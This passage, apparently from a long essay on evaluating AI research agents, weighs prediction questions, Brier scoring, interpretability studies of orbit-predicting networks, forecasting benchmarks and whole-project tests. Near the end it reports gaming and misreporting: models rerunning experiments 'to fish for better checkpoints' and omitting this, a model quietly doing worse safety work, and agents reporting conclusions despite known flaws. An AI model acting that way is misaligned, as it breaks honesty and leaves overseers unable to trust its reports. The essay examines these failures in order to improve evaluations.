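These percentages are illustrative, and real choice items could easily be worse at distinguishing the models. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but ten questions about one project aren't, because a single misunderstanding can affect all ten answers. Even with 275 independent items, G's model would look more likely by chance about one time in ten. The tester also has to have thought of G's model. If a third model leads to the keyed choice as often as F's on every item, no number of choices will distinguish the two.

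### Questions that tell models apart

The table lists five kinds of question that could distinguish F from G, or F from an agent that adds detergent merely out of habit.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer if the compound clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before an experiment | How much blocking will remain in the liquid at the top after spinning? | Hardly any |
| Change to one variable | What will happen with ten times as much enzyme? | Most of the blocking will disappear, because the clumps can't soak up that much |
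| Removal of a key assumption | This enzyme stops working in detergent. How would you check the compound now? | With a test that needs no detergent, such as spinning |
| Planted anomaly | Detergent also stops a drug that is known to bind properly from blocking this enzyme. What do you conclude? | The detergent test can't identify clumps here, because it also disrupts real binding |
| Transfer to a new case | A compound stops an antibody from recognizing a virus, and the curve is just as steep. What might be happening? | Clumps may be soaking up the antibody |

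An agent could answer some of these questions from memory, since spinning the sample and adding more enzyme are standard checks for clumps. The tester can guard against this by changing a fact, such as making the clumps lighter than water. The clumps will then float, and the liquid at the top will still block the enzyme. An agent that has only memorized the usual result will predict that the blocking disappears.

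Forecasts are more informative if the agent gives a probability. Testers usually score these forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. If F says there is a 90% chance that spinning removes the blocking, G says 20%, and the blocking disappears, F scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and G scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

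The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards an agent for reporting its uncertainty honestly. An agent that believes an outcome has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, but 0.30 if it reports 100%.

The score doesn't show how the agent arrived at its forecasts. If 90% of compounds with steep curves form clumps, an agent that knows only this figure can forecast 90% every time and average a score of 0.09. The tester should check whether the agent beats that score, and include plenty of compounds whose curves are steep for reasons other than clumping.

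### Which of the 29 decisions call for predictions?

At least nine of the 29 decisions already involve predictions, judging by the detailed wording that Price and colleagues give in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*. Scientists have to:

- choose a predictive model (5);
- decide what information would distinguish between potential solutions (13);
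- plan for the different results an experiment might give (15);
- compare results with predictions (19);
- judge whether an anomaly fits the model after all (20);
- reject solutions that don't fit the data (22);
- decide whether the model needs changing (23);
- look for ways their solution could fail (26);
- work out which new predictions it makes possible (27).

A tester could turn many of these into prediction questions with little extra work. For decision 15, the agent could list the possible results of its experiment, say how likely each one is, and explain what it would do next in each case. For decision 19, it should write down its prediction before it sees the result, or it may decide afterward that it had expected the result all along. Price's group coded only whether each decision came up, so the tester would have to ask the experts what they had predicted.

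The interviewer may also have to ask more about mechanisms than in a standard critical decision interview. Price and colleagues point out that the mental models described in research on naturalistic decision making, Klein's field, may include less about mechanisms than those of scientists and engineers. A fire commander may only need to know that a certain type of roof will soon collapse, but a scientist who wants to know whether a result will hold under new conditions usually needs to know why it occurred.

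### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model contains the right mechanism either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

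According to Newton, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force on a planet. They then searched for a formula that matched its predictions of the force in other cases. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were wrong, and three didn't include the distance.

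The researchers also applied this procedure to a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law all five times. The search for a formula therefore does not by itself explain the network's failure. But the extra training may not have drawn out everything the network had learned.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained several networks on game records until the networks almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers then trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, and an agent might likewise learn just enough biochemistry to choose the experiment in the answer key.

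Networks that relied more on the true state of the board also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. This suggests the difference matters in practice.

The researchers also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and had to predict the remaining force values. The results were mostly poor, though these models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and a physicist might not have guessed that either. All three models are also several generations old.

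Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that what a network learns about orbits depends on how researchers set it up. They gave the network exact coordinates, whereas Vafa's team had divided space into thousands of bins. They also added a little noise to the positions during training, then varied how many past positions the network could see.

With 100 past positions, the network computed the shape of the ellipse and continued the curve, much like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. With only two, it computed the force, as Newton would have. The researchers inferred this from the network's internal activity, which let them recover the ellipse's shape in the first case and the force in the second, both almost perfectly.

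The ellipse network predicted better, so a test of forecasting alone would have scored it higher, even though it had learned less about the mechanism. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works. They expect a network that has learned the forces to predict better in situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this. For instance, if a second star passed through a solar system, the orbits would no longer be ellipses, but a physicist could still calculate the forces.

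Their method is limited too because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, researchers may be able to read several quantities from a network's activity without knowing which ones the network uses. The networks were also small and trained only on orbits, whereas a language model's training includes physics textbooks. The experiments show that a network can predict very well without learning the mechanism, but not how common this is among AI research agents.

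### Predicting the results of real studies

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict the results of real studies, and how the models compare with experts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers and altered the result in a copy of each (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, 2024). Lippert, Dreber and colleagues used a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, 2024). Wen, Si and colleagues used pairs of competing ideas from AI papers (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology (*SciPredict*, 2026).

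| Study | Task | Language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real summary out of two | 81.4% right (average of 15 models) | 63.4% right (171 people) |
| Lippert and colleagues | Forecast the size of each effect | Correlation of 0.89 with the results (GPT-4) | Correlation of 0.87 (combined forecasts of 119 people) |
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the idea that worked better, in 45 pairs | 64.4% right (GPT-4.1 with extra training and a search tool) | 48.9% right (majority vote of five people) |
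| Sehwag and colleagues | Predict the result of an experiment | 14% to 26% right (15 models) | About 20% right |

The models did at least about as well as the experts in most of these comparisons, but the scores don't show how. In the neuroscience test, each model chose the summary whose wording it predicted better. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too. They may have understood the experiment, or only learned which results tend to go with which methods.

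Results from a much smaller model suggest that such patterns can be enough to score well on this test. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) reports that a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on neuroscience text, scored 63%, level with the experts. A model that small could hardly explain how a brain circuit works. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text in reverse order also matched or beat the experts. Larger models may do more than match patterns, but their scores on this test don't prove that they do.

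The AI models also had difficulty with different questions than the experts did. Question difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. If the AI models had used the same predictive models as the experts, they would probably have had difficulty with more of the same questions.

Wen and colleagues tried two ways of training GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. Before training, it got 51.4% right. When they trained it only on which idea had won in 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77.0%, so it learned to forecast without anyone teaching it why ideas succeed. When they trained it on its own written reasoning from cases it had got right, it scored 48.0%. The researchers suspect that this reasoning was poor because the model had been close to guessing when it wrote it.

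It doesn't seem to have relied on the most obvious clues. When the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, for example, its accuracy hardly changed. Its lead over the experts is less certain, since it got 29 answers right and they got 22.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gain for a model with eight billion parameters, from 20.13% to 77.1%, which put it ahead of much larger models without this training. Guessing between two ideas should give about 50%, and the model started below that, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer the question.

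Sehwag and colleagues found a bigger difference between models and experts in how well they knew what they could predict. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts got about 5% right when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% right when they gave the highest, while the models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. A scientist with a good predictive model should know roughly where it applies, so this is worth testing separately from accuracy.

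Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were right more often when they were more confident. But they measured confidence by how much more predictable one summary's text was to a model than the other's, while Sehwag's team asked the models to rate their own confidence. Models' self-ratings may not accurately reflect the information they have about their uncertainty. The newest models Sehwag's team tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so current models may rate themselves better. If testers asked for probabilities instead of ratings from 1 to 5, they could compare people and models using the Brier score.

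### Forecasting an agent's own experiments

Two studies from October 2026 test forecasts closer to those an AI research agent needs for its own work. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on changes to AI systems, such as new training methods, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would help. When the model could read about earlier experiments on the same system, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate test, records from other systems raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729.

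In one case, the prediction depended on knowing what a change would replace. In records from other systems, changes involving Muon, a training method, had mostly improved the results, so a statistical method that looked up similar experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the target system by 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But the target system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without seeing any records, Opus 5 had predicted a loss of 0.035.

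An expert would presumably have reasoned that a change can't bring its usual benefit to a system that already has that benefit. The forecast is therefore some evidence that Opus 5 had more than a list of methods that usually work. But it is only one example, and the researchers chose it to illustrate how the lookup method can fail.

Past results helped more than extra reasoning did. On one system, letting the model reason as long as possible raised the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. With brief reasoning and records of past results, the correlation rose to 0.892. Scientists also learn a lot from seeing how experiments turn out, so this doesn't rule out that the agent has a predictive model. But it suggests that testers should give agents and experts the same records before comparing their forecasts.

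Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting separately from the choice of experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. A naive forecast assumes that the score will be the same as last time. Models have so far closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. Yet the best model in the main test chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. Good choices may not require very accurate forecasts, perhaps because an agent can try an experiment that uses few resources and drop it if it fails.

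The experts made no forecasts in this test, so they might have done no better than the models. The estimate of the lowest possible error also leaves out variation in how the Coder might carry out the same instructions, so the models may be closer to the limit than they appear.

Agents sometimes make forecasts without being asked. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early before it ran the next one. A tester could score these predictions from the trajectory, without asking a question that might influence the agent.

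### Do the agent's written reasons settle the matter?

F's notes may mention clumps and G's may mention single molecules. Reading the notes is enough to learn how F and G reasoned only if the notes are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the reasoning that led to the choice.

Models' stated reasoning often doesn't show how they reached their answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues swayed models' answers by suggesting a wrong one or reordering the options. The models' reasoning didn't mention this influence, much as shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that a model may keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

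Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, but cautions that failing to mention a hint is not the same as being unfaithful in general. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent's notes may therefore be a better guide to its reasoning when it does a calculation with many steps than when it makes a familiar choice, such as adding detergent, that it could make without writing anything.

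Notes can also contain a good argument that the agent didn't use. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between reasoning that contains enough information to support the answer and reasoning the model relies on to reach it. To check whether F relies on its notes, a tester could edit them to describe single molecules instead of clumps, then ask for the centrifuge prediction. If F still predicts that the blocking will disappear, the notes didn't determine its answer. Its predictive model might still involve clumps, but the tester would have learned this from the prediction, not the notes.

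Testers can also check whether the factors an agent calls important actually affect its decisions. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factors that a model called decisive and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. If an agent says it suspected clumps because the compound was chemically unusual, the tester could run it again with a more ordinary compound and the same steep curve to see whether it still suspects clumps. Testers can repeat this hundreds of times with an AI agent because each run starts with no memory of the earlier ones, whereas a scientist would soon notice what the testers were doing.

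Even a faithful explanation may not describe a predictive model, since an agent could truthfully report a rule such as "I add detergent whenever the curve is steep." The agent's notes can still help the tester decide what to test. Vafa and colleagues' method requires researchers to specify in advance which model of the world they are looking for. A tester who reads about single molecules in G's notes knows to ask about the centrifuge.

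### Does the agent need the expert's model?

Nobody can observe an expert's predictive model directly either, so asking for so much evidence from an agent may seem unfair. Price's group inferred the experts' models from what they said in interviews, and people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. The fairest comparison would give experts and agents the same prediction questions.

The same answers could still justify different conclusions about a biochemist and an agent. A biochemist can't have memorized thousands of protocols, and she learned much of what she knows by running experiments, whereas an agent may have read nearly every published protocol. Suppose a tester starts with odds of 5 to 1 that the biochemist uses the mechanism and 1 to 5 that the agent does. If each gives answers that multiply the odds by 20, the odds rise to 100 to 1 for the biochemist but only 4 to 1 for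 the agent. Testers can reasonably disagree about the starting odds, but they shouldn't assume the odds are the same for both.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how an agent reaches its answers. A laboratory that only wants to weed out clumping compounds needs reliable forecasts, and it has reason to put some trust in an agent that has been right about 500 new compounds. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of planets very well, even though they left out the forces and so wouldn't meet Wieman and Price's definition of a predictive model.

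This is a good defense of an agent that will work on cases like those tested. But research often moves on to different cases, such as an unfamiliar enzyme or a new instrument, where past accuracy is a poorer guide. A correct model of the mechanism would help the laboratory judge whether the forecasts will still hold. Anyone who claims that an agent can predict results should therefore say which kinds of cases the tests covered and how much those cases differed from one another.

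An agent might also have a different and better predictive model than the expert's. That would fit the neuroscience results, where AI models answered more questions correctly than experts did and had difficulty with different ones. As with choices, the best check is to run experiments on the cases where the agent and the expert disagree. If most of the agent's predictions in those cases are right, it probably doesn't share the expert's predictive model, and the laboratory should give its forecasts more weight than hers.

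## Do decision scores add up to the ability to do research?

An agent could do well on separate tests of all 29 decisions and still be unable to finish a project. Klein and MacGregor would have expected this, since they didn't think small skills add up to expertise. They thought people become experts through something like a metamorphosis, and that anyone who wants to identify an expert's skills should start with how the expert relates to the whole task.

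When the biochemist saw the steep curve, she realized what was probably wrong, which test to run and what to expect, at more or less the same time. A test would score these as three decisions, but all three scores might measure the same piece of knowledge.

Decision scores might predict research ability without explaining it, just as a vocabulary test is a decent guide to who speaks French well. The vocabulary test works because people who know many words have usually done a lot of talking and reading.

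There is some evidence that students who make these decisions well also solve problems better. Wieman and Price cite a 2020 study by Burkholder and colleagues of first-year university students solving introductory physics problems. How closely the students followed the decisions was "well correlated" with whether their solutions were correct. In exam answers from another course, the relationship depended on the type and difficulty of the problem. This makes sense because a strong student can solve an easy problem without writing down any assumptions. Wieman and Price also describe students who investigated a hidden circuit in a simulation. Their success matched how well they made decisions 3 to 26.

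In both cases, the researchers tried to explain the success of a piece of work by looking for decisions in that same work. A student who finishes a problem has more chances to show good decisions than one who gets stuck halfway, so some of the relationship between decisions and success comes from how they were measured. Students who know more physics will also tend to do better on both measures.

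Decision scores can also be less informative about AI agents than about students. A student who has learned to choose good simplifications has usually solved hundreds of problems, and has got better at algebra and checking along the way. But a developer can train an agent only on multiple-choice questions about simplifications, and a high score on such questions would then be very little evidence that the agent can do the other work that research requires.

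### What would 29 good decisions add up to?

The simplest way to combine decision scores is to multiply them. Suppose a project requires each of the 29 decisions once, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right is:

0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23

Some of the 29 decisions involve reflecting on earlier ones, so the agent might catch some of its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, each decision stays wrong only 2.5% of the time:

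0.975²⁹ ≈ 0.48

An agent that repaired 90% of its mistakes would get everything right 86% of the time. Without any repairs, improving the first choice from 95% to 97% would raise the figure only from 23% to 41%. So in this calculation, it matters a great deal whether an agent acts on its doubts. Some agents found serious flaws in their own work and reported their original conclusions anyway, which is a reason not to assume that half of all mistakes get repaired.

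These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, so none of them is a forecast of how often a project will succeed. The agents in the table all average 95% on their first choices.

| Assumption | Chance that every essential decision ends up right |
|---|---|
| 29 independent decisions, all essential | 23% |
| The same, but the agent repairs half its mistakes | 48% |
| Each decision comes up three times, with no repairs | 1% |
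| Only five of the decisions are essential, with no repairs | 77% |
| The agent gets everything wrong in one project out of 20 and everything right in the others | 95% |

Real projects probably involve a mixture of these. Wieman and Price found that the number of times experts returned to a decision varied dramatically between interviews. Experts also had to make some decisions together. An agent that picks the wrong predictive model will probably ask for the wrong information too, so its mistakes will cluster. Some mistakes do little harm. If the biochemist had ordered a fresh batch of her compound first, she would have lost a few days but could have run the detergent test afterward.

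An average can also hide a weakness that makes projects fail. An agent that makes 28 of the decisions perfectly but never questions whether a result is believable scores 97%. That is a higher average than any agent in the table has, yet the agent would fail every project in which the first result was wrong.

The same problem arises with lists of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, used published work and brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks involved in AI research. It rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, and suggested tracking the fraction that AI has automated. That fraction could reach 90% while research speeds up only slightly, if the remaining tasks take most of the time.

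### How do agents do on whole projects?

Testing agents on whole projects avoids the problem of combining scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. For comparison, the researchers used a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Sol nor Fable had seen.

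Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading. After Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded gains outside the scope of the task, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The researchers then tried newer models that had probably read the paper during training. These models also fell short of the published result, so having the right idea wasn't enough. Fable 5.1 started to build the published method but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. If the experiments failed because of a bug in the agent's code, it should have fixed the bug and continued. But experts who saw only those experiments might have agreed with the decision to stop, since giving up on something that keeps failing is often sensible. A decision test that supplies the experimental results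 doesn't check whether an agent can find such a bug.

Epoch also tested six models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to check their own work wouldn't have helped much.

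GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on an index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. For this pair, adding up scores from other tests would not have revealed the 17-point difference in the quality of real work. Nobody knows whether a decision test would have revealed it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The researchers write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents dropped ambitious targets within a day and never changed their approach. These look like poor decisions about goals (3)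 and how well the approach was working (25).

The original authors know the problem better than almost anyone, so they are hard to fool with a polished report, but they may also favor work that resembles their own. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that an agent can succeed at every engineering step and still produce research that experts reject.

Other measures show much faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest time horizon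 was about one hour.

A 27-hour task must involve many decisions, so a model that can complete one must either decide well or recover from its mistakes. Recovering is easier when the answer can be checked, because the agent can often test its own work. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, which are harder to check, and judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

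OpenAI's figures don't quite fit the idea that agents carry out work well but judge it badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in November its agents completed 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Monitoring a run mostly means judging whether the numbers look right, while the coding tasks presumably require more execution.

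However, researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they gave agents only routine monitoring but the hardest coding, the rates would differ even for agents equally good at both. If researchers start giving agents harder tasks as the models improve, the overall rate will understate progress.

### Has anyone given the same agents both kinds of test?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have given the same agents both a separate test of their decisions and whole research projects, and then compared the scores. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* comes close, but the agents' failures and results come from the same runs, as in the studies of students.

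Claude Fable 5.1 roughly matched the best human experts at choosing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, but in Epoch's test it couldn't reproduce a method that it had probably read about. This might mean that choosing experiments well isn't enough to do research. Or Fable 5.1 might have done better in Jaffe and Sherburn's test because another model wrote the code, or because Epoch's task was harder. We can't tell which explanation is right from one model's results on two very different tasks.

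### What could a list based on people miss?

Price and colleagues' list of decisions comes from people who could do only a few things at once. A chemist who can test three compounds a week has to narrow down forty candidates (decision 6) and set priorities (decision 14). An agent working on a computer may be able to test all forty overnight. A test that rewards careful narrowing would then penalize the agent for skipping a step it didn't need.

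An agent that tries everything needs a different kind of care, because its best result may be luck. Suppose it tests forty useless methods, and luck alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the forty will typically score about 2.2 points above the average. Luck is less likely to mislead a scientist who reports the best of three experiments. The agent should repeat the winning experiment before believing the result.

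Running trials in parallel can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Narrowing down which trials to run therefore still matters when each one is expensive, and a tester should set a realistic budget and let the agent decide how to use it.

Both models in Epoch's test exploited the scoring by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless change look good. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Someone coding these trajectories for the 29 decisions might give credit for repeating an experiment, since careful scientists do this to check whether a result is believable. To tell the difference, the coder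 has to check whether the agent averaged the repeats, which is good practice, or reported only the highest result.

Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Human scientists exaggerate too, but they are unlikely to tell an interviewer about it. The items on the list closest to honest reporting are choosing appropriate conclusions (21) and deciding how to present the work (29), but an agent could present its work persuasively and still mislead readers. A test for agents should compare the report with the logs and score honesty separately.

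OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Scientists interviewed about their successes would be unlikely to mention this kind of failure.

Such failures matter more when an agent works in a team. In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An agent in this position doesn't need to make some of the 29 decisions, such as whether a problem is important in its field. But people rely partly on its reports to decide what to pursue, so it needs to tell them when a result is shaky. Owen and Bye point out that misleading reports make AI less useful for research because a person then has to check everything.

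The right weights for the decisions therefore depend on the agent's job. For an agent that only monitors training runs, spotting anomalies (20) might count for half the score. For one that works alone for six days, knowing when to change its approach might matter most, so a single total would suit neither agent.

Execution needs its own score. Agent C, which chose the right experiment for the yeast and then swapped two column labels, would have passed a test of decisions. A mistake like that can also spoil later decisions, because the agent then reasons sensibly from false results. Adding an execution score to the total wouldn't capture this effect, so a tester could run some projects twice, once with the agent writing its own code and once with a reliable program doing the work. If the agent succeeds only with the reliable program, its decisions probably aren't the problem.

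### What happens when agents train on the list?

Price and colleagues published their list of decisions, so developers can train agents on it. The list was meant to be used this way with students. In the course described in *An equitable and effective approach to introductory mechanics* (2021), students followed a template based on the decisions in class, homework and exams, and the instructors told them that it mirrored how experts solve problems. Wieman and Price see great benefit in connecting teaching and testing this openly.

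A student who does well on an exam with the template may miss the same decisions without it, so an instructor would also have to set a problem without the template. Agents need this check too, probably more than students do. Nobody would expect Zeng and colleagues' very small model to run a laboratory, but it did well on the test by training on cases that followed the same rules.

Keeping the test questions secret would stop agents from memorizing the answers, but a developer could still write thousands of similar questions and train an agent on them. That training might do some good, because an agent that has practiced doubting results may catch more mistakes in real projects. Researchers could measure whether it does.

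### How could researchers find out whether decision scores predict research?

Researchers would need three scores for each agent: one from a decision test, one from existing tests of whole tasks, and one from new projects that nobody has used for training or for designing the tests. They could then check whether the decision and whole-task scores together predict success on the new projects better than the whole-task score alone.

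A simple correlation between decision scores and project scores wouldn't settle whether decision scores add up to the ability to do research. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the two scores would probably rise together anyway, just as children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older.

The arithmetic shows how misleading a high correlation can be. Suppose whole-task scores correlate at 0.70 with scores on the new projects. Used alone, they explain 0.70², or 49%, of the variation between agents. Decision scores correlate at 0.60 with project scores and at 0.70 with whole-task scores. The share of the variation that the two explain together is:

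(0.70² + 0.60² − 2 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.51

The decision test adds only about two percentage points, despite its correlation of 0.60. If its correlation with the whole-task scores were only 0.40, the same calculation would give 61%, and the test would add 12 points. A decision test is more useful if it measures something the other tests don't.

The number of agents the study needs depends on which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers would need about 30 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 160 to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one. There aren't 160 very different models, and running one model in five harnesses doesn't produce five independent agents. A study of realistic size could therefore detect a large improvement but would probably miss a small one.

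Researchers can learn more from testing a few agents if they predict where each will fail. An agent that plans well but seldom doubts its results should fail mainly in projects where an early result is wrong. One that trusts the right results but plans badly should have more trouble when the budget is tight. Experts who don't know the agents' scores would first judge which decisions each project depends on. If the agents then fail in the predicted projects, researchers can learn something from the separate decision scores that they can't learn from an overall ranking.

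For the new projects, researchers could follow Kirgis and colleagues and use unpublished papers, with the original authors grading the results. At least one other expert should also grade each result, in case the authors prefer their own approach. The graders shouldn't know which agent did the work or how it scored on the decision test. The researchers should include some projects that led nowhere, so that an agent can earn credit for stopping.

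Projects like these don't stay new for long. By the time Epoch finished writing up its test of training methods, companies had released models whose training data probably included the answer. Researchers would therefore have to run all the agents within a short period, using fixed versions of the models, and write down their predictions before the projects begin.

Cost is a serious obstacle. Thirty agents working on 20 projects each would make 600 runs, which at $3,000 a run would cost $1.8 million in computing alone. Each agent's score would still be imprecise. If researchers recorded only success or failure, an agent that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points over 20 projects. Grading the work on a finer scale would make the scores more precise.

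The study should also include pairs of agents that differ only in whether their training included the list of decisions. If the agent trained on the list does better on both the decision test and the new projects, it has learned something useful about research. If only its decision score is higher, researchers can't use that score to compare it fairly with agents that weren't trained on the list.
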